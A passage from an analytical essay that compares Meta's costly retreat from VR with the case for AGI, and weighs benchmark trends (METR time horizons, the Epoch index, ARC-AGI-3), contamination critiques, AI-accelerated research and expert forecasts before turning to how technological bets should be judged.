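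None of these totals is the cost of VR alone. Reality Labs also develops AR devices and smart glasses, which can take photos, play music and answer questions but do not surround the wearer with a virtual world. Meta does not report the loss on each product. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that most of the division's investment would go to glasses and wearables, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*. Sales of the glasses had more than tripled in 2025. The $83.6 billion total therefore overstates what Meta lost on VR, probably by a lot.

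Even so, the division's revenue covered only about 10% of its costs in 2025. Much of the spending was on research for future products, so this does not mean that Meta sold each headset for a tenth of what it cost to make.

Meta (2026) reported that Reality Labs lost another $4.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $4.62 billion in the second. In the third, it lost $4.13 billion and its revenue fell by 6% to $443 million, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, attributed the fall in revenue to weaker sales of Quest headsets, which growing sales of AI glasses only partly offset. KultureGeek's *Meta Quest : face au recul des ventes* adds that Meta had raised its headset prices, which probably hurt sales.

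Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, which would bring its total losses since 2020 to about $102 billion. It expects the loss to shrink to around $15 billion in 2027 as it moves money to other priorities, "primarily AI".

### What Meta closed

The retreat from VR became obvious in January 2026, when Meta laid off about 10% of Reality Labs staff. It also closed three VR game studios, Armature, Sanzaru and Twisted Pixel. In February it shut down Horizon Workrooms, a virtual space for business meetings, according to ITC.ua's *Meta отключает Horizon Worlds на VR-гарнитурах Quest*. Meta also paused a programme to let other manufacturers use its headset software.

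Meta then scaled back Horizon Worlds in VR but did not close it entirely. In March it announced that it would remove the app from its headset store by the end of the month and end access from headsets on 15 June, while keeping the mobile version. A few days later Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, partly reversed the decision. People could keep using existing games in VR for the "foreseeable future", but The Shortcut's *Meta says it isn’t shutting down Horizon Worlds VR after all* reports that these games would get no new content. Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, explains that Meta still planned to end headset access to worlds built with its newer software.

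By November, Meta was also making Horizon Worlds less prominent on phones. Luna found that recent updates had removed the feed of virtual worlds from the Horizon mobile app for some users.

Meta still plans to release its Meta VR Glasses in spring 2027 for $1,300. But Zuckerberg said in October that the company would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs".

### A forecast made with 96% confidence

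Zuckerberg had a product to sell, so his public confidence may not show what he believed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum is a better example of a sincere forecast. In 2022 the post argued that most social activity would take place in VR by 2030. It is now titled *Most social activity will reside in VR by 2036*.

Nearly all the evidence was about what headsets would soon be able to do. They would follow the wearer's gaze and facial expressions, show the surrounding room through cameras and become light enough for the wearer to forget about them. By about 2026, their screens would be as sharp as the eye could perceive. The author also explained why conversation works better in VR than on a video call. For example, people can look at each other, and a group can split into smaller conversations because nearby voices sound louder. But the main evidence that other people would want to talk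 in VR was that the author already preferred it.

When a reader asked for a precise probability, the author gave 96% that more than half of all voice conversation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would take place in VR by the end of 2030. Another reader offered to bet $1,000 against the author's $10,000. For someone who really believed the 96%, this was a very good bet. On average it would gain

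0.96 × $1,000 − 0.04 × $10,000 = $560

The bet would be worth taking at any probability above about 91%. The author was at first "very open" to it but then backed out, explaining that "my actual beliefs are softer and broader". The author had used "most" social activity to mean most of it in the places that seemed important, such as machine learning research. The author also admitted to having answered too quickly, and later changed the date in the title to 2036.

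Simple arithmetic would have exposed the forecast's problem earlier. The author compared headsets with smartphones, which more than 85% of people had adopted. If headsets became equally common and everyone talked the same amount, each owner would need to do about 59% of all their talking in VR for half of all conversation to happen there. One reader made a similar point by listing where people talk, such as homes, schools, restaurants and building sites, and argued that even perfect headsets available immediately would not move half of all conversation into VR by 2030.

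The author was good at predicting hardware. After a news report mentioned that Apple's first headset would have a mysterious third screen, the author guessed that it would face outwards and display the wearer's eyes. The Vision Pro, released in 2024, had such a screen. The forecast about conversation has four years left but looks hopeless. Someone can therefore understand a technology well and still be badly wrong about how many people will use it.

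### What makes an analogy sound

VR and AGI have a lot in common, but a long list of similarities is not enough to make an argument from analogy sound. Both attracted enormous sums of money, famous executives described both as inevitable, and people have repeatedly predicted that each was a few years away. Mark Zuckerberg has invested in both.

In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth in many ways. They orbit the Sun, and some of them rotate and have moons. But these similarities are not what makes the Earth habitable, so they provide little reason to expect life elsewhere. A more relevant similarity, such as an ocean of liquid water, would have been better evidence than all of them together.

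Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, proposes two conditions for a good argument by analogy. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no important difference that would break it. Someone who argues that AGI will fail because VR failed therefore has to explain why VR failed and show that AGI has the same problem.

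### Why VR disappointed

Dave Karpf, who studies the history of predictions about digital technology, thinks virtual reality's main problem was a lack of demand. He made this argument in *Wired* in 2021, just as Zuckerberg announced his plans for the metaverse, and returned to it in 2026. By 2021, he wrote, companies had basically solved the technical problems. Headsets were light and affordable, and there were hundreds of fairly successful games. But swinging a virtual sword soon becomes tiring, and few people wanted video meetings that required even more attention.

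Karpf calls the underlying mistake the Field of Dreams fallacy, after the baseball film: "If you build it, they will come." He predicted that the headsets of 2026 would be better and cheaper, but doubted that people would find more to do with them. In 2026 he concluded that he had been right, because people had tried the metaverse and dropped it once the novelty wore off. He admits he was not certain in 2021, since so much money and engineering talent might have made a difference.

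VR also faced a problem that most products do not, because its shared spaces need many users before they are worth using. A virtual office is useless to the first person who enters it. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post described how people would log on at different times, find an empty room and leave. Meta's spending on these spaces could not ensure that people's friends would use them.

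Others blame the hardware more. Another reader reported feeling sick and dizzy every time they tried VR, even with the latest headsets. Meta seems to think bulk was a serious obstacle, since its new VR Glasses weigh only about 100 grams, roughly a fifth as much as a Quest 3. Its engineers made them that light by moving the computer into a separate unit that connects by cable.

The two explanations are hard to separate, since people may not want a product because it isn't good enough. A headset as comfortable as sunglasses might be popular even though today's headsets are not. But the sales figures favour Karpf's explanation. If hardware were the only obstacle, sales should have risen as headsets improved. Instead, IDC counted fewer headsets in 2022 than in 2021, and Meta's sales were still falling in 2026. The higher prices explain part of the recent decline but not the earlier one.

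Meta's VR Glasses will provide some further evidence, though not a clean test. *What Meta VR Glasses Mean for the Future of Quest* (Hayden, 2026) notes that they have a narrower field of view than the Quest and cost much more, and that Meta is marketing them for work and video instead of games. If they sell well anyway, weight was probably a large part of the problem. If they sell badly, the price could still be the reason.

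#### Why the explanation matters for AGI

Whether VR should make anyone more pessimistic about AGI depends on why VR disappointed. Suppose a forecaster has studied ten comparable projects, and engineers got the technology to work in seven. She is 95% sure that people would want AGI if it worked, so she puts its chance of success at 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%.

If she adds VR to her list as a technology that worked but that few people wanted, engineers have succeeded in eight cases out of eleven, and her estimate for AGI rises slightly to 8/11 × 0.95, or about 69%. If she decides instead that the headsets never worked well enough, engineers have succeeded in only seven of the eleven, and her estimate falls to about 60%.

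The numbers are invented, and VR was so much easier to build than AGI that its technical success should hardly count in AGI's favour. But the numbers illustrate that VR's commercial failure is evidence against AGI only to the extent that VR's engineers failed, or that demand for AGI is also in doubt.

### VR and AGI compared

| | Virtual reality | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it is possible | Working headsets since 1968 | Human brains |
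| Working product | Yes | AI systems sell well, but people dispute whether any is AGI |
| Known route | Yes, at least in outline | Disputed |
| Demand | Weak outside games | Rarely doubted |
| Value of partial success | Low for social uses until many people join | High, because even limited systems do useful work |
| Who pays | Mainly Meta, from its advertising profits | Several companies, their investors and their customers |

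#### Possibility and a known route

Nobody had to argue from physics that VR headsets were possible, as people do for AGI, because anyone could try one on.

Carmack has worked on both technologies. In November 2019 he gave up his full-time role at Oculus to work on AGI. In his announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2019), he wrote that in games, aerospace and VR he had always had at least a vague "line of sight" to the solutions, even when they were unconventional or unproven. He chose AGI because he wanted to find out how he would do with a problem whose solution was not in sight.

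In the same announcement, which UploadVR quotes at greater length, Carmack called AGI possible and "enormously valuable", and said he had a "non-negligible chance" of making a difference. He compared his reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of a huge payoff seems to outweigh everything else. So he thought the possibility of AGI justified working on it, but he didn't treat it as a reason to expect success.

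Carmack's remark is one engineer's impression, made three years before ChatGPT. People who think today's methods only need more computing power would say that we can now see a route to AGI. But if his description still holds, developers might never manage to build AGI, and so never find out whether people want it. VR did not face that risk, because its developers knew roughly how to make a better headset, though they could not get most people to use one.

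Fully immersive VR, which would be indistinguishable from real life, would be a closer comparison to AGI. Dreams suggest it is possible, since a sleeping brain can produce the experience of being somewhere else. Nobody knows how to build a machine that does this on demand, just as nobody has a proven method for building AGI. But Meta put hardly any of its money into such a machine, so the lack of one shows little about what heavy spending can achieve.

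#### Demand

Employers already pay for cognitive work, and AI companies' revenue is growing fast, so few people doubt there would be buyers for AGI. But believers in VR could have made a similar argument. People spend vast sums on travel, offices and entertainment, and VR seemed to offer a cheaper substitute for all three.

Virtual reality turned out to be a poor substitute for travel. Karpf points out that a virtual visit to the Grand Canyon is not a holiday, or even a trip. A headset can reproduce the view, but people also go on holiday to get away from home and spend time together. A large market for travel therefore doesn't guarantee a market for virtual travel.

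This objection applies less to AGI because AGI, by definition, does cognitive work at least as well as people do. Clients might well refuse to use a system whose contracts looked right but contained more mistakes than a lawyer's, but such a system would not be AGI. Even if the problem first showed up as weak sales, the cause would be that the system wasn't capable enough.

People sometimes want a human to provide a service even when a machine could do it equally well. Parents may want human teachers for their children, for example, and patients may want human doctors. Such preferences could limit how widely people use AGI, but they would not prevent it from existing. The metaverse, by contrast, consists largely of people using it, so it fails if nobody does.

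#### Partial success and funding

Companies can sell AI systems that fall far short of AGI. A program that only summarises documents is useful to its first customer even if nobody else uses it. Revenue from each improvement can therefore help fund the next. Better VR headsets brought in much less revenue because they did not give most people a reason to start using VR.

This makes AI funding depend less on faith in a distant goal, but does not guarantee that the money will lead to AGI. If limited systems are profitable enough, companies may make them cheaper and more reliable instead of pursuing general intelligence.

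Funding for VR also depended heavily on one company. In 2025 Reality Labs used up about 19% of the $102.5 billion operating profit from Meta's social media and messaging apps. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could keep funding VR for years despite weak sales, and cut back when he changed his mind. Several rival companies are trying to build AGI, so no single executive could end the effort. But the sums are far larger. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than Reality Labs lost in the previous six years combined. AI companies also rely on outside investors, who may be less patient than Zuckerberg was.

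### What the comparison can refute

VR was feasible and well funded, but it has not become as widely used as its backers promised. If success means meeting that promise, VR is a counterexample to some people's claim that a feasible technology with enough money behind it is certain to succeed. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, however different VR is from AGI.

When Meta announced the closure of Horizon Worlds on its headsets, Karpf saw many people on social media argue that companies had called the metaverse inevitable and were now saying the same about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. He agrees that no digital future is inevitable, but warns against taking the comparison further. He thinks that the finances of generative AI do not add up, that its products work less well than their promoters claim, and that it damages public goods such as the web. But he does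 not think people are ignoring it, since some are becoming addicted to chatbots.

His second complaint, that the products work less well than promised, is the most relevant to AGI, but it concerns capability, where VR offers the least guidance. Critics who think AI systems will never become reliable enough to replace people need evidence about AI systems, not about how few people used Horizon Worlds.

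The comparison is more useful for judging what executives say. Daly compares Zuckerberg's campaign for the metaverse with his current one for "superintelligence", and argues that confidently calling the technology inevitable helps him persuade shareholders to be patient with enormous investments. In Daly's account, Zuckerberg presents a technically possible future as imminent, then changes what counts as success if people don't adopt it. Daly says the metaverse's failure does not prove that AI will fail, because AI is already useful in ways the metaverse never was.

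If Zuckerberg would have sounded equally confident whether or not a technology was going to succeed, his confidence is no evidence that it will. The same is true of his spending, to the extent that he was willing to spend heavily either way. This removes a reason for optimism about AGI only for people who relied on his judgment, and it isn't a reason for pessimism.

### Is VR merely late?

Believers in VR can reply that it hasn't failed and is only taking longer than people expected. Neural networks also disappointed for decades before they succeeded. Headsets have improved greatly since 1990. Meta said in November 2026 that millions of people still use the Quest 2 and Quest Pro, according to Engadget's *Meta's Quest 2 and Quest Pro reach 'end of feature development'*. Zuckerberg still sees VR as a step towards glasses that blend virtual objects with the real world. He also expects Reality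 Labs to move towards profitability, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*.

Nobody can rule out that VR is merely late. Karpf expects Silicon Valley to promote it as the future again within ten years, though he doubts it will go any better. But a claim that a technology is late is only as strong as the evidence that it is getting closer. Headsets have become sharper, lighter and far cheaper, which is good evidence of progress in VR as a device. There is only poor evidence that VR is becoming a place where most people work and socialise. That depends on how many people choose to spend time there, and Meta has closed its virtual meeting rooms and stopped adding to its virtual worlds on headsets.

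Smart glasses might succeed instead, but they are a different product, even if some people would call their success a late victory for VR. VR promised to take the wearer out of the real world, which most of the glasses Meta sells today don't do. Counting them as VR would be like counting a very good translation program as AGI because it came out of AI research.

Even if VR eventually becomes popular, Zuckerberg's five-year forecast from 2021 and the market forecasts of 2016 were wrong. VR would still be evidence against inferring from heavy spending that AGI will arrive by a particular date. It would no longer be evidence against the claim that feasible, well-funded technologies eventually succeed, but anyone who defends that claim by waiting indefinitely for VR has to allow AGI just as much time.

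## What does measured AI progress add to the argument?

The best sign that a missing technology is merely late is that people are getting closer to it, and researchers have built many tests that help check this for AI. If an AI system can do work this year that no system could do two years ago, its engineers must have found a method for at least that work, whereas the existence of brains and the size of AI budgets are little evidence of whether anyone has found a method. Test results are therefore mainly evidence about whether someone will find a method for AGI by a given date.

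How much measured progress adds to the argument depends on which abilities are improving. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea can still expect today's methods to produce better and better programmers. To change that person's mind, a test has to measure something that today's methods supposedly cannot do.

### Three measures of progress

#### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people.

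METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The system should then succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

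GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in early 2026. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

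#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one number. A simple average would not work, because developers test their systems on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch's index instead estimates a capability C for each system and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that they match the observed scores as closely as possible:

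expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.2, a system five points above that difficulty should score 73%, and a system ten points above it should score 88%. Two systems can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

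GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent pace at about 14 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 14 points a year would double the horizon about every four months, close to METR's own figure.

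#### ARC-AGI-3

Sceptics doubt that AI systems can learn something new, and ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing this. ARC Prize puts the AI system into small games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. The score is higher when a system needs fewer actions compared with people, so a system can solve a game and still score low because it used too many actions.

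When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI system was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. On the same day that it scored 62.7%, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

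Within six months, new results cast doubt on the March score as proof that today's methods cannot learn new rules. The gap between Astra's two scores also shows how much the software around the model matters. Because an AGI is a system and not just a model, that software can count as part of one, but only if it also helps with tasks outside the test.

### From a trend to a date

If the trend continued long enough, AI systems would be able to do projects of any length. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and compares METR's recent doubling time with its older one.

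| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| A working year | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| A 40-year career | December 2029 | Early 2033 |

If the trend continues at the faster pace, raising the target from a year's work to an entire career delays the projected date by only about 19 months. But these are dates for completing half of a set of software tasks, and several more steps separate that from AGI.

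The starting point is uncertain. METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) had expanded that set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. When a system passes nearly all the long tasks, a few results can change its measured horizon substantially. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace, progressing from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year. METR has since added much longer tasks, but their difficulty ratings depend partly on estimates of how long people would take.

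A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of 50% success leaves out reliability entirely. METR replies that its trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar, and it expects similar trends at higher success rates, though it cannot accurately measure the horizon for 99% success. On the curve above, a system with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. If the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, requiring 99% success delays any milestone by about two years.

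METR's tasks also cover only a small part of cognitive work. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AGI has to do essentially all cognitive work, so the field where AI is weakest determines when AGI arrives. If that field is a thousand times behind software, reaching software's current level takes ten doublings, or about three years at the fast pace and six at the slow one. If progress there is slower, or has stalled, we cannot use the software trend to predict when AGI will arrive.

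Nobody knows how long the trend will last either. METR found that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that later levels off can look exponential at first, so the data so far cannot rule out a plateau.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that one point on a benchmark, or one doubling of the horizon, is always the same amount of capability. Tests can show that one system is better than another without showing how much better, or how far either is from AGI. This weakens any argument that measures the remaining distance. It does not affect observations such as the fact that AI systems now complete week-long programming tasks they could not complete in 2024.

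### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores overstate what AI systems can do, though their case for the impossibility of AGI rests on other grounds. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some leading models could also reproduce solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data.

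Memorised solutions make a system look better than it is, but many of the flawed tests make it look worse by rejecting correct programs. Leading systems initially scored only about 23% on a successor benchmark built partly from private code, though Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of this drop reflects harder tasks.

They also point to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Developers choose training data and select results with popular benchmarks in mind, so scores can rise faster than ability. Fresh or secret problems reduce the risk of leaked answers, and no system can memorise the answer to a mathematical problem nobody has solved. But developers can still train on similar problems, so success may reflect preparation rather than general ability.

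Landgrebe and Smith concede that AI systems keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination, and that a faulty benchmark does not show that an ability is absent. Their criticism gives good reason to distrust any single score, but much less reason to distrust a trend that appears across many tests with different faults.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times in METR's tests come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR thinks the times are probably too long, because its testers did not know the projects as well as an employee would. If real experts were five times faster at every task, a horizon of 40 hours would become eight hours. This would delay the trend by about eight months without changing its pace. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would also distort the pace.

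### Work without an answer key

METR's original tasks had clear instructions, and a computer could check the results. Much professional work has neither feature. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics by letting systems try many solutions and rewarding the ones that pass a check. This is harder when success takes months to confirm or experts disagree about it. Progress on tasks that a computer can check may therefore not carry over to work that calls for judgment.

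For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

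Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar gap in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the agents mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. Still, METR's results suggest that the newer models have not closed the gap.

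According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate of AI agents used by the company's own researchers rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggle to plan experiments and that their work can contain serious mistakes even when it looks finished.

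Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of real research tasks only when the tasks take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine minutes at Google. These horizons are far shorter than a working week. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

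The same data show more progress on longer tasks. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Both trends can be real if agents are getting better at hard tasks but still fail many easy ones. Researchers may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

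If AI's performance on real work lags behind its performance on tests by a constant factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, or about a year and a half at METR's recent pace. If reliability improves more slowly, as Naam's figures suggest, the gap will keep widening and the tests will become a worse guide to when AGI will arrive.

A model can also score highly and still have poor judgment. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's newest model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found that it could solve extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted.

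### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A trend could also accelerate if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI. How much it accelerates depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a better model speeds up research by 10%, and the resulting progress leads to further speed-ups, each r times as large as the one before. If r is 0.5, the speed-ups add up to 20%. If r is 0.9, they add up to 100%. The total grows without limit only if r is 1 or more.

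Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that these feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, which in the example means that r is still below 1.

Newer evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three unreleased models better than anything the public had seen.

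The result surprised people who follow the field closely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks AI may be able to fully drive its own improvement within a year.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, and Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals during part of the fast period. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Their finding conflicts with METR's conclusion,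 and nobody outside Anthropic can settle the disagreement without the evidence that was removed.

OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, reports that OpenAI's version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch's 14 points. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said that an agent had contributed important ideas.

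METR's finding does not necessarily contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because AI could double the speed of research once without making it double again. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion.

### What forecasters conclude

Forecasters have seen most of this evidence, but their dates for "AGI" refer to different things. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, hosts forecasts for two kinds of general AI. The easier one must pass a set of tests that includes a mathematics exam for school leavers and an old video game. The harder one must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges and assemble a model car with a robot's hands. If AGI means a system for cognitive work, it would not need to handle physical objects.

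In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting other events). Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question, July 2026 | August 2028 |
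| Metaculus, harder question, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The last two rows assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%, not 50%. The institute has also warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, and the survey came before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic.

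The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems can complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's latest measurement, about a week, is well short of that. The group has since revised its forecasts, and in April 2026 it estimated that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

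In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that *scaling up current approaches* would produce AGI. People sometimes cite this as evidence that most experts don't expect AGI, but someone could give that answer and still expect AGI by 2035, because researchers might find a better approach. The survey is evidence that AGI needs a new idea, but it does not show how likely the respondents thought AGI was. They also answered before the systems of 2026 existed.

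### Why people with the same data differ by decades

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers then at Epoch AI, recorded a conversation about why their forecasts differed. They worked in the same office with the same data, but Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15.

Part of the gap between Erdil and Barnett came from their views before they studied AI. Erdil would have guessed that growth of 30% a year was about 200 years away, while Barnett would have guessed the late 21st century. The forecast date also depends on the milestone. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce growth of 30% a year, so he gave a later date for that growth than for the technology.

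Their main disagreement was about which abilities count. Erdil was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics but thought that few jobs depend on it. He cared more about whether AI could carry out a plan, adapt when circumstances changed and use common sense, and he saw much slower progress there. At the time, a Claude model playing a *Pokémon* game had needed 72 hours to get out of a cave, even though its training data probably included many guides to the game.

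Erdil supported this with a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often find hard what people find easy. In chess, it took about 100,000 times as much computing power and software progress to go from an average club player to a world champion. He inferred from this wide gap between people that evolution had never optimised them for chess. By contrast, nearly everyone has common sense, which suggests that evolution refined it over a long time and that engineers will find it hard to match. This is reasonable as a tendency but unreliable as a rule, because nearly everyone can also hold a conversation, and AI systems learned to do that before they became good at advanced mathematics.

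The same test result can therefore have a different likelihood ratio for different people. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 30% chance that today's methods are enough for AGI. One thinks rapid progress in coding is five times as likely if those methods are enough as if they are not, and raises her estimate to 68%. The other expects rapid progress either way, uses a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and ends at 34%. More coding results of the same kind will not bring their estimates together, but better results on judgment and open-ended research might.

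Barnett asked Erdil why he did not "update all the way". If a forecaster can predict that she will move her date closer again next year, she should move it now. Over about a year and a half, Erdil had shortened his forecast for AI that can do any remote job from 40 years to 30, mostly because AI companies' revenue grew faster than he had expected. He replied that he had not revised his views often enough to show a bias. METR's report on Anthropic has since led more people to shorten their forecasts, which strengthens Barnett's point. But forecasters in earlier decades repeatedly had to move their dates further away, so a few years of revisions in one direction do not guarantee that the next one will go the same way.

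## How should a technological bet be judged?

Forecasters who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can still agree that it is worth investing in, because a bet can be good even if it will probably fail. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of returning twenty times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. An investor who puts in $100 gets back 0.1 × $2,000 = $200 on average. If she can afford to lose the $100, she should take the bet, even though she has a 90% chance of losing it.

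Whether a technology is worth trying is a separate question from whether it will probably succeed. An investor who backs AGI has judged only that it is worth trying.

### Good bets that usually fail

In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos advised always taking a 10% chance of a hundredfold payoff, but warned that such bets fail nine times out of ten. The foundation Open Philanthropy applies the same reasoning to charity. It will fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail, because a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths is worth as much on average as preventing 500 for certain. In the most successful venture capital funds, about a fifth of the investments produce 90% of the returns.

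Taking every such bet makes sense only if each one is small compared with what the investor owns. If she stakes everything each time, she has only a 1% chance of having any money left after two bets.

The bets also have to be independent. Suppose she splits $2,000 equally among twenty projects like the one above. A single success returns her $2,000, and her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if all twenty projects rely on the same unproven idea, they succeed or fail together, and she has a 90% chance of losing everything. The leading AI companies all train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, so investing in several of them offers little protection if this method cannot produce AGI.

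### When the payoff is a guess

These calculations are only as reliable as the estimate of the payoff. A $1 trillion project needs a 2% chance of success to break even if success would return $50 trillion, but a 20% chance if it would return $5 trillion. Nobody knows which payoff is closer to the truth, because no one has sold an AGI.

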